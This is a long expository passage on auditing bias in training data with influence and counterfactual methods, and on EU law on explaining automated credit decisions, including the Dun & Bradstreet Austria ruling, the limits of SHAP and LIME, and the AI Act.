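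The German records label account holders as good or bad credit risks, and a logistic regression trained on them favoured older people. The top pattern, women aged 45 or over, covered 5 per cent of the training records. Retraining without them reduced the gap between age groups by 55.2 per cent. The second pattern, men of the same age who had duly repaid all their credit, covered 6.25 per cent of the records, and removing them reduced the gap by 35.8 per cent.

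Pradhan and colleagues also used a model that predicts whether New York police would frisk people they had stopped, with records of 72,548 people. The top pattern covered 16.9 per cent of the records, and removing those records reduced the racial gap by 25.6 per cent. The top patterns matched Black people whom officers had frisked and white people whom they hadn't.

These reductions were measured by retraining the model, so they don't depend on the influence estimates being right. The groups are root causes of bias, as Pradhan and colleagues call them, only in a narrow sense. The patterns found in the German data consist mainly of older people with good credit ratings. Removing these people weakens the link between age and credit in the file, whether the bank favoured older customers or those customers repaid more reliably. Pradhan and colleagues point out that deleting the entire file would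 leave a model that is perfectly unbiased but guesses at random.

Gopher can also suggest editing records instead of deleting them. It suggested changing the records of the women aged 45 or over to those of men under 45, which reduced the gap by 42.0 per cent. An auditor can learn from this which features matter, but a bank that made these edits would be training its model on false records.

Pradhan and colleagues planted records designed to make a model less fair. A standard outlier detector found none of them, but when the researchers clustered the data and ranked the clusters by estimated influence, the top two contained almost 70 per cent of the planted records. Gopher's method can therefore lead an auditor to faulty records that look ordinary individually.

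### Household incomes in the census file

In the Adult census dataset, men are far more likely than women to have high incomes, but the income data appear to be flawed. According to Pradhan and colleagues, earlier studies had shown that the dataset records household income for married people. Because it contains more married men than married women, this would make men look richer than they are.

Gopher didn't find this fault directly. For a small neural network trained on the file, removing each of Gopher's top three patterns reduced the gap between men and women by only 12.0, 11.0 and 6.0 per cent respectively. One pattern covered divorced or separated women aged 45 or over. Yet Pradhan and colleagues report that removing all the married people, about 47 per cent of the file, would almost eliminate the gap.

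Pradhan and colleagues explain that the pattern for married people scored too low to make the list because it covers so many records. But dividing its reduction of nearly 100 per cent by 47 per cent gives a score of about 2.1, and the same calculation gives only 1.5 for the top-ranked pattern, so married people should have come first. The most likely reason they didn't is that Gopher ranked the patterns by estimated influence, and the researchers found that the estimates for this network, which had just ten hidden units, were far too low.

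Even with a perfect ranking, the auditor would only have known to look at the married people, and she would still have had to find out what "income" means in their records.

### If the label had been different

Deleting a record is a blunt way to ask what it contributed. Yao and Liu (2023), in *On the Cause of Unfairness*, estimate what would happen if the record stayed in the file with a different label, group or feature. They replace a record $z$ with an edited version $\hat z$, so the formula subtracts the edited record's pull from the original's:

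$$\Delta F \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla F^{\top} H^{-1} \big[\nabla \ell(z) - \nabla \ell(\hat z)\big]$$

Suppose one of the married, high-income people in the toy model had a low income instead. The edited record's gradient is +0.8 and the original's is −0.2, so the gap changes by 0.3 × 10 × (−1.0) / 100 = −0.03. That is five times the estimated effect of deleting the record.

Changing a person's group in the data is harder than changing their label. If a loan applicant had been a man instead of a woman, her job, income and savings might have differed too. Yao and Liu train a generative network to turn women's records into realistic men's records with as few changes as possible. They then label each new record with the original model's prediction, which is questionable in a bias audit because the auditor is investigating that model. Yao and Liu say the edited records are rough approximations,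 not causal estimates of what would have happened to the person.

The researchers tested the method on artificial data, criminal-risk records, the Adult dataset and photographs of faces. Replacing the most influential records with edited versions and retraining improved all three of their fairness measures. Changing labels worked well on the real data but not on the artificial data, which had clean labels. It became more effective on the artificial data once they added label errors.

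In another test, they changed labels in the Adult file at different rates for men and women. The records with the highest influence scores had false labels much more often than randomly selected records did. When they instead overrepresented high-income men in the file, almost all the highest-scoring records belonged to men. The method can therefore distinguish some faults that feature scores can't, at least when the fault is large and deliberately introduced.

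The scores are a good way to choose which files to check against pay slips, but a high score doesn't show that a label is wrong. In the toy model, changing the person's income label closes 0.03 of the gap whether the original label was a clerical error or correct.

*Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) applies a similar idea to one person's result. The method searches for a version of the training set, with some labels changed, that would have led a neural network to a different prediction for that person. If changing a few doubtful labels would reverse a rejection, the rejected person has a reason to ask where those labels came from.

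### Influence in deep networks

Influence functions rely on assumptions that hold for the toy model but not for most deep networks. The formula uses the inverse of $H$, which exists only if the loss curves in every direction. Suppose two parameters affect a network's output only through their sum. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss is flat in that direction and $H$ has no inverse. Deep networks have many such directions. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) notes that even approximate versions still take a lot of computation for large models.

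Recent evidence on accuracy is mostly discouraging. *Under the Influence* (November 2026) reports that influence functions are highly sensitive to random differences between training runs and tend to miss the effects of groups. Missing group effects is particularly serious for bias audits, since a gap between men and women rarely comes from one record. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data. According to *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025), adding a little noise to the training data or removing a few examples can also change the rankings considerably.

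Other results suggest that the scores still carry useful information. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* cites work on large models in which influential examples shared a line of reasoning with the prediction, and not just similar words. And researchers have been improving the methods:

- *MathaMAGICal* (2026) uses MAGIC, which follows the effect of each example through the whole training run instead of relying on the curvature at the end. It fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that chance no longer affects the result.
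- *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) scores whole subsets of the training data. Its tests include removing the top-ranked subset to see whether the prediction changes, and recovering records that the researchers had poisoned.
- *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* calculates the worst case for an influence score under limited changes to the training data, so that an auditor can see whether a ranking is secure.

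MAGIC is probably the most important of these for auditing a particular model, because it estimates what that training run would have produced without a given example. Older methods estimate the average result of new runs without it. But MAGIC's calculation is exact only if training is smooth, and *MathaMAGICal* found that its validity depends on the training recipe. MAGIC also extrapolates in a straight line from the full dataset. In the toy model, removing five people causes a change of −0.06, but extrapolating from even an exact slope would give −0.03.

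The safest way to use any of these methods is to produce a short list of suspect groups, then retrain the model without each group a few times with different random seeds. For Gopher's small network, one retraining took about ten seconds. Retraining a large language model may require too much computation, and an outside auditor is unlikely to have the developer's training code.

The auditor also has to know which prediction to start from. When Adebayo and colleagues ranked training images by influence, the hidden hospital tag showed up only if they started from a tagged image.

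### What the file can't say about its labels

G-AUDIT, Gopher, and the method of Yao and Liu either take the recorded label as given or test alternatives to it without determining which is true. They would return the same results for both invented worlds in the health-cost example. Telling those worlds apart would require an independent measure of need.

A biased label can make an attribute look harmless. Suppose a disease is twice as common in one group, but doctors diagnose only half the cases in that group and all the cases in the other. The recorded rates are then equal, so group membership has a utility of zero and G-AUDIT would rank it last.

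Detecting sampling bias also requires outside evidence. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises comparing the data with the population the model will be used on. An auditor can look for bias in one part of a dataset by comparing it with the rest, but she needs a good estimate of that population to detect bias in the whole dataset.

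Some of the missing evidence may be in the records of how people made the dataset: where the examples came from, who labelled them and on what instructions, and which cases they left out. ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) gives an example from skin images taken at two clinics with different cameras. One clinic mainly treated people at high risk of skin cancer, and the other was a general dermatology practice with far fewer cancer cases. One of them also regularly put rulers in its photographs to track how lesions grew. An auditor who knows this can see why a camera or a ruler might predict cancer, and that the association will probably disappear when patients send in phone photographs.

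Such records are often incomplete. *State of abdominal CT datasets* found no established quality checklist for public medical-image datasets, so its authors created one with seven categories of bias. They rated each dataset's risk as low, moderate or high, and wrote "not available" where the documentation had too little information to judge. Auditors could sensibly do the same, because a blank entry might otherwise be mistaken for low risk.

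Documentation can also be wrong, and the auditor still needs tests such as retraining to find out how much a fault affected the model. But she would have learned more about the Adult file's gap between men and women from one sentence explaining whose income the file records than from Gopher's top three patterns.

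## A refused phone contract: explanations as evidence in European law

People rejected by a model almost never get to see its training data, and few can run the model themselves. In the European Union, however, they can often demand an explanation. The leading case on what that explanation must contain is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, decided on 27 February 2025.

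### Ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in the case as CK. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-assessment company, had scored her automatically, and the result suggested that she couldn't afford the contract.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires for automated decisions. The company challenged the order, arguing that a trade secret protected everything it hadn't already told her. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019, a federal court found that this didn't explain how the company had arrived at her score. The ruling became final, but the company told her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was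 responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough.

CK then went to Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert. The expert thought that she should receive at least four things:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the formula
- the value the company gave her on each factor
- the ranges within which different people get the same value

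The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores that the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. She had good reason to check it, because the company had sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, although the operator had rejected her for poor credit. The Vienna court worried that if nobody could verify explanations, companies could send out false ones.

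The case wasn't about discrimination, but a customer who suspected that her sex or address had counted against her would need much the same information.

### What the court required

The scoring company owed CK an explanation even though it was the phone operator that refused the contract. In a 2023 case about Schufa, a German credit bureau, the Court of Justice ruled that a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* applies that rule to CK's case.

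The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, and had to tell her which of her data the company had used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the company used them. The main purpose of the explanation is to let people exercise their GDPR right to contest the decision.

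Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because most people couldn't follow either. But a company can't refuse to explain a system just because it is complicated. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. If the Vienna court confirmed that the "equal weighting" score the company sent her differed from the assessment the operator had relied on, the company also had to explain why.

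A company that wants to protect a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must hand over the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian law generally denied access if it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court of Justice ruled this incompatible with the GDPR.

The judgment therefore gives CK a right to a true explanation, but not a general right to the evidence she would need to check it. Other people's scores, for example, would go to the authority or the court first. The Vienna court still had to decide what the company must send her.

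### Would a list of scores be enough?

*Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical SHAP explanation of a credit score. The average score is 650, and an applicant called Alice has 720.

| Feature | SHAP score |
|---|---|
| High income | +30 |
| No late payments | +25 |
| Low debt compared with income | +20 |
| Long credit history | +10 |
| Recently opened account | −10 |
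| High use of available credit | −5 |
| **Total** | **+70** |

The list is short and names the data, so it meets part of the court's standard. It probably isn't enough on its own, because it doesn't show what would have changed the result. The −10 for the new account is an average over many combinations of known and unknown features, and closing the account could change Alice's score by much more or much less. If the lender required 730, she couldn't tell from the list whether she would have passed without the account. In the earlier example of the degree and the driving licence, the same SHAP scores fitted one model in which losing the licence would reverse the decision and another in which it wouldn't.

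SHAP scores can also misidentify the data the company used. Conditional SHAP can give a nonzero score to a feature that the model ignores, and marginal SHAP can give zero to a decisive one. LIME's weights describe a surrogate model, whereas the court asked for the procedure that the company actually applied.

The judgment doesn't mention SHAP or LIME. Bauer and colleagues think the court had counterfactual explanations in mind, which describe a change to someone's data that would have led to a different decision. Their reading fits the court's suggestion, but the court said only that a national court could accept such an explanation, not that companies must provide one. A company could reasonably send a few SHAP scores along with the results of changing the person's data.

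A German court has since asked for something closer to feature scores. According to Bauer and colleagues, the Regional Court of Bayreuth ordered a credit bureau in 2025 to disclose how much weight each item of data had and what the score would have been without it. But leaving out one item at a time can miss a joint effect. Suppose a bureau rejects anyone who has recently moved house or changed jobs. If an applicant has done both, leaving out either fact doesn't change the decision, so neither appears to matter, although together they are the whole reason for the rejection. SHAP would divide the effect between them. The bureau also has to decide what its formula should use in place of the missing item, the same choice that separates marginal from conditional SHAP.

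SHAP raises a separate legal problem because its background data often consists of real people's records, and the GDPR restricts using personal data for new purposes. Bauer and colleagues argue that both judgments assume companies may use such data for explanations, but neither court discussed the question.

### Wrong about her, or wrong about somebody like her

CK wanted an explanation so that she could challenge the decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what she would have to show to get it reversed. Suppose a lender accepts people whose chance of repaying is above a threshold $\tau$. Let $p(x)$ be the true chance for people with recorded features $x$, and $\hat p(x)$ the model's estimate. They distinguish four levels of contestability, from strongest to weakest:

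- Normative contestability: the lender rejected someone who would in fact have repaid.
- Epistemic contestability: the decision doesn't follow from her true features, because her true chance and the model's estimate are on different sides of $\tau$.
- Somewhere contestability: the model makes a wrong decision of this kind for some record close to hers.
- Somewhere inaccuracy: the model's estimate is wrong for some record close to hers, even if every decision nearby is right.

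Only the first two are grounds for reversing her decision, and LIME can establish only the last. An applicant might be sure that a higher income never makes people less likely to repay, but find that LIME gives her income a negative weight. If she is right about income and the surrogate fits well enough, the model must be wrong somewhere near her case. Freiesleben and colleagues prove this for neighbourhoods in which LIME draws the features independently. The fit is good enough if the surrogate's mean squared error is smaller than the variance of its income term. An accurate model's prediction would never fall as income rises, so it would come closest to the surrogate's falling line by staying flat. Even then, the error would be at least as large as this variance.

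But the model may still be right about the applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues show this with an invented lender whose model uses only one feature, on a scale from 0 to 1. We can call it income, $x$, and suppose the true chance of repaying is also $x$. The model's estimate is $2x$ for incomes below 0.5 and $2 - 2x$ otherwise, so it wrongly falls as income rises from 0.5 to 1. They use a threshold of 0.5, but a threshold of 0.7 makes it possible to compare two rejected applicants.

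| | Income of 0.68 | Income of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of repaying | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Model's estimate | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Model's decision | Reject | Reject |
| Correct decision | Reject | Accept |
| LIME's weight on income | −2 | −2 |

LIME describes the model perfectly in both neighbourhoods, and both applicants would be right to find the −2 strange, but only the applicant with the higher income has been wrongly rejected.

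Freiesleben and colleagues also give an example from the German credit records in which a decision tree rejected someone who asked for 1,344 marks but would have accepted the same person for 1,382. LIME gave the amount a positive weight, as if borrowing more made people safer. This suggests that the tree is unreliable for applicants like this one, but it doesn't show which of the two decisions is wrong. The researchers had let the tree grow without limit, and it was right in only 68 per cent of test cases, whereas approving everyone would have been right in 70 per cent.

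Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. A suspicious explanation, such as a negative weight on income, could well justify a review, in which someone with access to the model and better records could check the applicant's own case.

The standard is also different for discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues set aside. If a rejected job applicant can show that she would have got an interview if she were white, with everything else the same, she may not need to prove that she was the better candidate. Huang and Grote think this can be enough to demand that the employer revoke the decision. Running the model again with only her race changed shows whether she would have got the interview, which a SHAP or LIME score for race doesn't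 establish.

Cases involving proxies require more evidence. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and was turned down for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests. Even if a better test result would have got him an interview, he would also need evidence from outside the model to show that his illness had lowered the result and that it didn't matter for the job.

### Evidence that could reverse a decision

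Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender to reverse a decision by its own standards.

The first is predictive multiplicity, which means that equally well-supported models disagree about the same person. Suppose the lender trains 100 models with the same procedure but different random choices, and 70 reject an applicant while 30 accept her. If she should be accepted, 70 models are wrong, and if she should be rejected, 30 are. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about her:

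$$P\big(\hat d(x) \ne d(x)\big) \;\ge\; \min\big\{P(\hat d(x)=1),\; P(\hat d(x)=0)\big\}$$

Here $\hat d$ is a model's decision, $d$ is the correct one, and 1 means "accept". This is good evidence that the decision was partly arbitrary, but the bound can never exceed 50 per cent, so it can't show that a rejection is more likely to be wrong than right. Biased labels could also lead all 100 models to reject her, and the bound would then be zero.

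Incorrect data can give her a stronger case. If the lender has recorded someone else's court judgment under her name, and the model accepts her once the record is corrected, the lender has little reason to stand by the rejection. To find such errors, she needs to see her data and run the model on a limited number of altered records, which Freiesleben and colleagues call "what-if" access.

She could also submit evidence that the model never considered. A student accused of cheating might produce early drafts of her essay, and someone a health-cost algorithm passed over might produce test results showing how ill she is. This is often the closest anyone can get to showing that a decision was wrong about a person, and it is the only one of the three that can correct for a biased label in an individual case. But it helps only those who know to object, and the label stays the same for everyone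 else.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people may already have a right to all three kinds of evidence under the GDPR. The Court of Justice's suggestion about varying the data supports a right to what-if information, and the right to express a view supports a right to extra evidence. The claim about multiplicity is more speculative because it relies partly on a recital, an introductory passage without the same legal force as the articles. Training many models would be expensive, and what-if access could reveal commercial secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if a company can't support people who want to contest its decisions, perhaps it shouldn't automate those decisions.

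### When the bank writes the explanation

The company that rejects someone usually also chooses how to explain the rejection. A bank, for example, has little reason to give a rejected customer anything she could use against it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with cooperative situations, such as developers looking for faults in their own model, where everyone wants the most useful explanation.

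The bank doesn't have to lie, because it can choose among many defensible explanations. Bordt and colleagues tested how much difference some of these choices make:

- Method: four methods explained the same prediction for one person in census income data. SHAP gave a large score to the first of 12 features, while a method based on counterfactuals considered the ninth the most important.
- Model: a linear regression and a random forest trained on diabetes records agreed on 94 per cent of predictions. Even where they agreed, their SHAP explanations could be quite different.
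- Background data: in a toy example with two groups, using everyone instead of only the person's own group moved almost all of the credit from one feature to the other.
- Counterfactual: for each person in the German credit records, there were more than 100 changes to choose from that would have reversed the decision.

A bank could therefore tell a customer that she needed a higher income, which might be true, and not mention that a different postcode would also have been enough. Huang and Grote point out that a complete check for discrimination has to include combinations of features. An employer's model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her if she were a white man. With ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,023 combinations to test. Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people run the model a limited number of times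 on changes they choose.

Deliberate deception is possible too, as researchers have built models whose explanations hide their reliance on a protected attribute.

Methods also often disagree when nobody has an interest in the result. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed data scientists and compared six explanation methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on four real datasets. One of their measures is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, so two top-five lists with three features in common score 0.6. The methods often disagreed, and data scientists tended to settle disagreements with rules of thumb. A disagreement doesn't prove that either method is wrong, because LIME and SHAP measure different things. Blattner and colleagues also found that some disagreements between explanations of credit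 models disappear when related features are grouped. But a customer who receives only one explanation can't tell that there was another.

In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024), Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg studied whether customers could catch a company that made up its explanations. The customers, or an auditor, pool many decisions and explanations and look for contradictions. But a local explanation describes the model only near one person, so another customer's decision can contradict it only if that customer is close enough. If an explanation covers a tenth of the range of each of six independent features, and customers are spread evenly over those ranges, only one customer in a million is close enough. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that the number of cases needed for an audit can become enormous when there are many features, and that it depends heavily on how local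 the explanations are. A company could therefore make its explanations harder to check by narrowing them.

An auditor who can invent records close to one customer's doesn't have to wait for a similar real customer. Bordt and colleagues go further and argue that once an auditor can query the model, she should ignore the company's explanations and test the model directly. They are right about the company's explanations, but this isn't a reason to give up SHAP. An auditor can run it herself, with background data she has chosen, and use the scores to decide which changes to test. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that her tests may resemble explanation methods, but they want her to design the tests rather than the company.

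### What the AI Act adds

The GDPR gives CK a right to know how the company used her own data, but not how it built its model from other people's. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has rules about training data, but they mostly concern the developer, the organisation that uses the system and the authorities. The table compares the Act's main provisions with the right CK relied on.

| Provision | Who has the duty | Who receives the information | What it covers |
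|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The company responsible for the automated decision | The person it concerns | How the company used her data to reach the result |
| AI Act, Article 10 | The developer | Nobody outside automatically | How the developer chose, labelled and checked the data |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The developer | The organisation that uses the system | How to interpret the output, and the system's limits |
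| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that uses the system | The person affected | The system's role in the decision, and the decision's main elements |

These AI Act provisions apply to high-risk systems, such as those that score people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Article 10 comes closest to addressing the questions that SHAP and LIME can't answer. It requires developers to track where the data came from and how people labelled it, look for biases that could lead to discrimination, and identify gaps in the data. The data must be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

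Developers also have to state what they assume the data measure. If the developer of the American health-cost algorithm had written down that it was using cost as a measure of need, an auditor would have had a specific claim to check, though checking it would have required patients' health records as well as the training file.

Under Article 13, a bank that buys a scoring system must get enough information to interpret its output and use it properly. This can include feature scores. But *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026), which studied a system for managing intensive-care beds, concludes that explanation methods can't fulfil all of the Act's obligations by themselves. Risk management and legal assessment, for example, need separate work.

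Article 86 gives the rejected person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations". The right applies when a decision based on a high-risk system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's rules, it isn't limited to solely automated decisions, so it could help someone whose application a bank employee rejected after looking at a score. But Article 86 doesn't mention the training data, so a bank could explain a decision fully and accurately under it even if the model had learned from prejudiced labels.

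Most of these duties don't apply yet, because an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. It is less clear whether people can use Article 86 before those dates, because it covers only high-risk systems but is in a different chapter of the Act from the postponed rules.

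Borrowers can rely on two other EU laws without waiting for the AI Act. The GDPR already applies. The new consumer credit directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, gives them a right to a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment, including its logic and risks. It also lets them ask for a human review.

### Who may see the training data

None of these provisions gives a rejected customer the right to inspect the training data. Data protection authorities can demand all the personal data and other information they need for an investigation. Once the high-risk rules apply, the authorities that enforce the AI Act will also have full access to the training, validation and test data. The customer can complain to either kind of authority, but she depends on its willingness and ability to investigate.

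Bauer and colleagues report that an Austrian authority can examine a company's secrets without showing them to the customer. In Germany, people have to enforce their right to an explanation in the civil courts, which can't keep secrets from the opposing party. Schufa uses only logistic regression and boosted trees, gives consumers simplified explanations in an app, and discloses the full details only to data protection authorities. Bauer and colleagues see this as a way to avoid the risk of a lawsuit exposing more sophisticated models.

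Many courts and authorities also lack the expertise to judge whether SHAP scores or counterfactuals explain a model adequately. Bauer and colleagues therefore propose an independent intermediary that would hold companies' models, training data and documentation. It would send individuals explanations of the decisions made about them and report to regulators on each model's most influential features and its performance for different groups.

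This would take the choice of method and background data away from the company, which has an interest in the result. If the company paid for the service, the intermediary could also have a conflict of interest, which Bauer and colleagues suggest limiting through regulatory oversight and rotation. Besides drawing SHAP's background sample from the training data, the intermediary could use the data to compare labels between groups, look for missing groups and retrain the model without suspect records. It would still need other evidence, which the company may never have collected, to find out whether a "bad risk" label reflected a borrower's behaviour or a bank's treatment of her.
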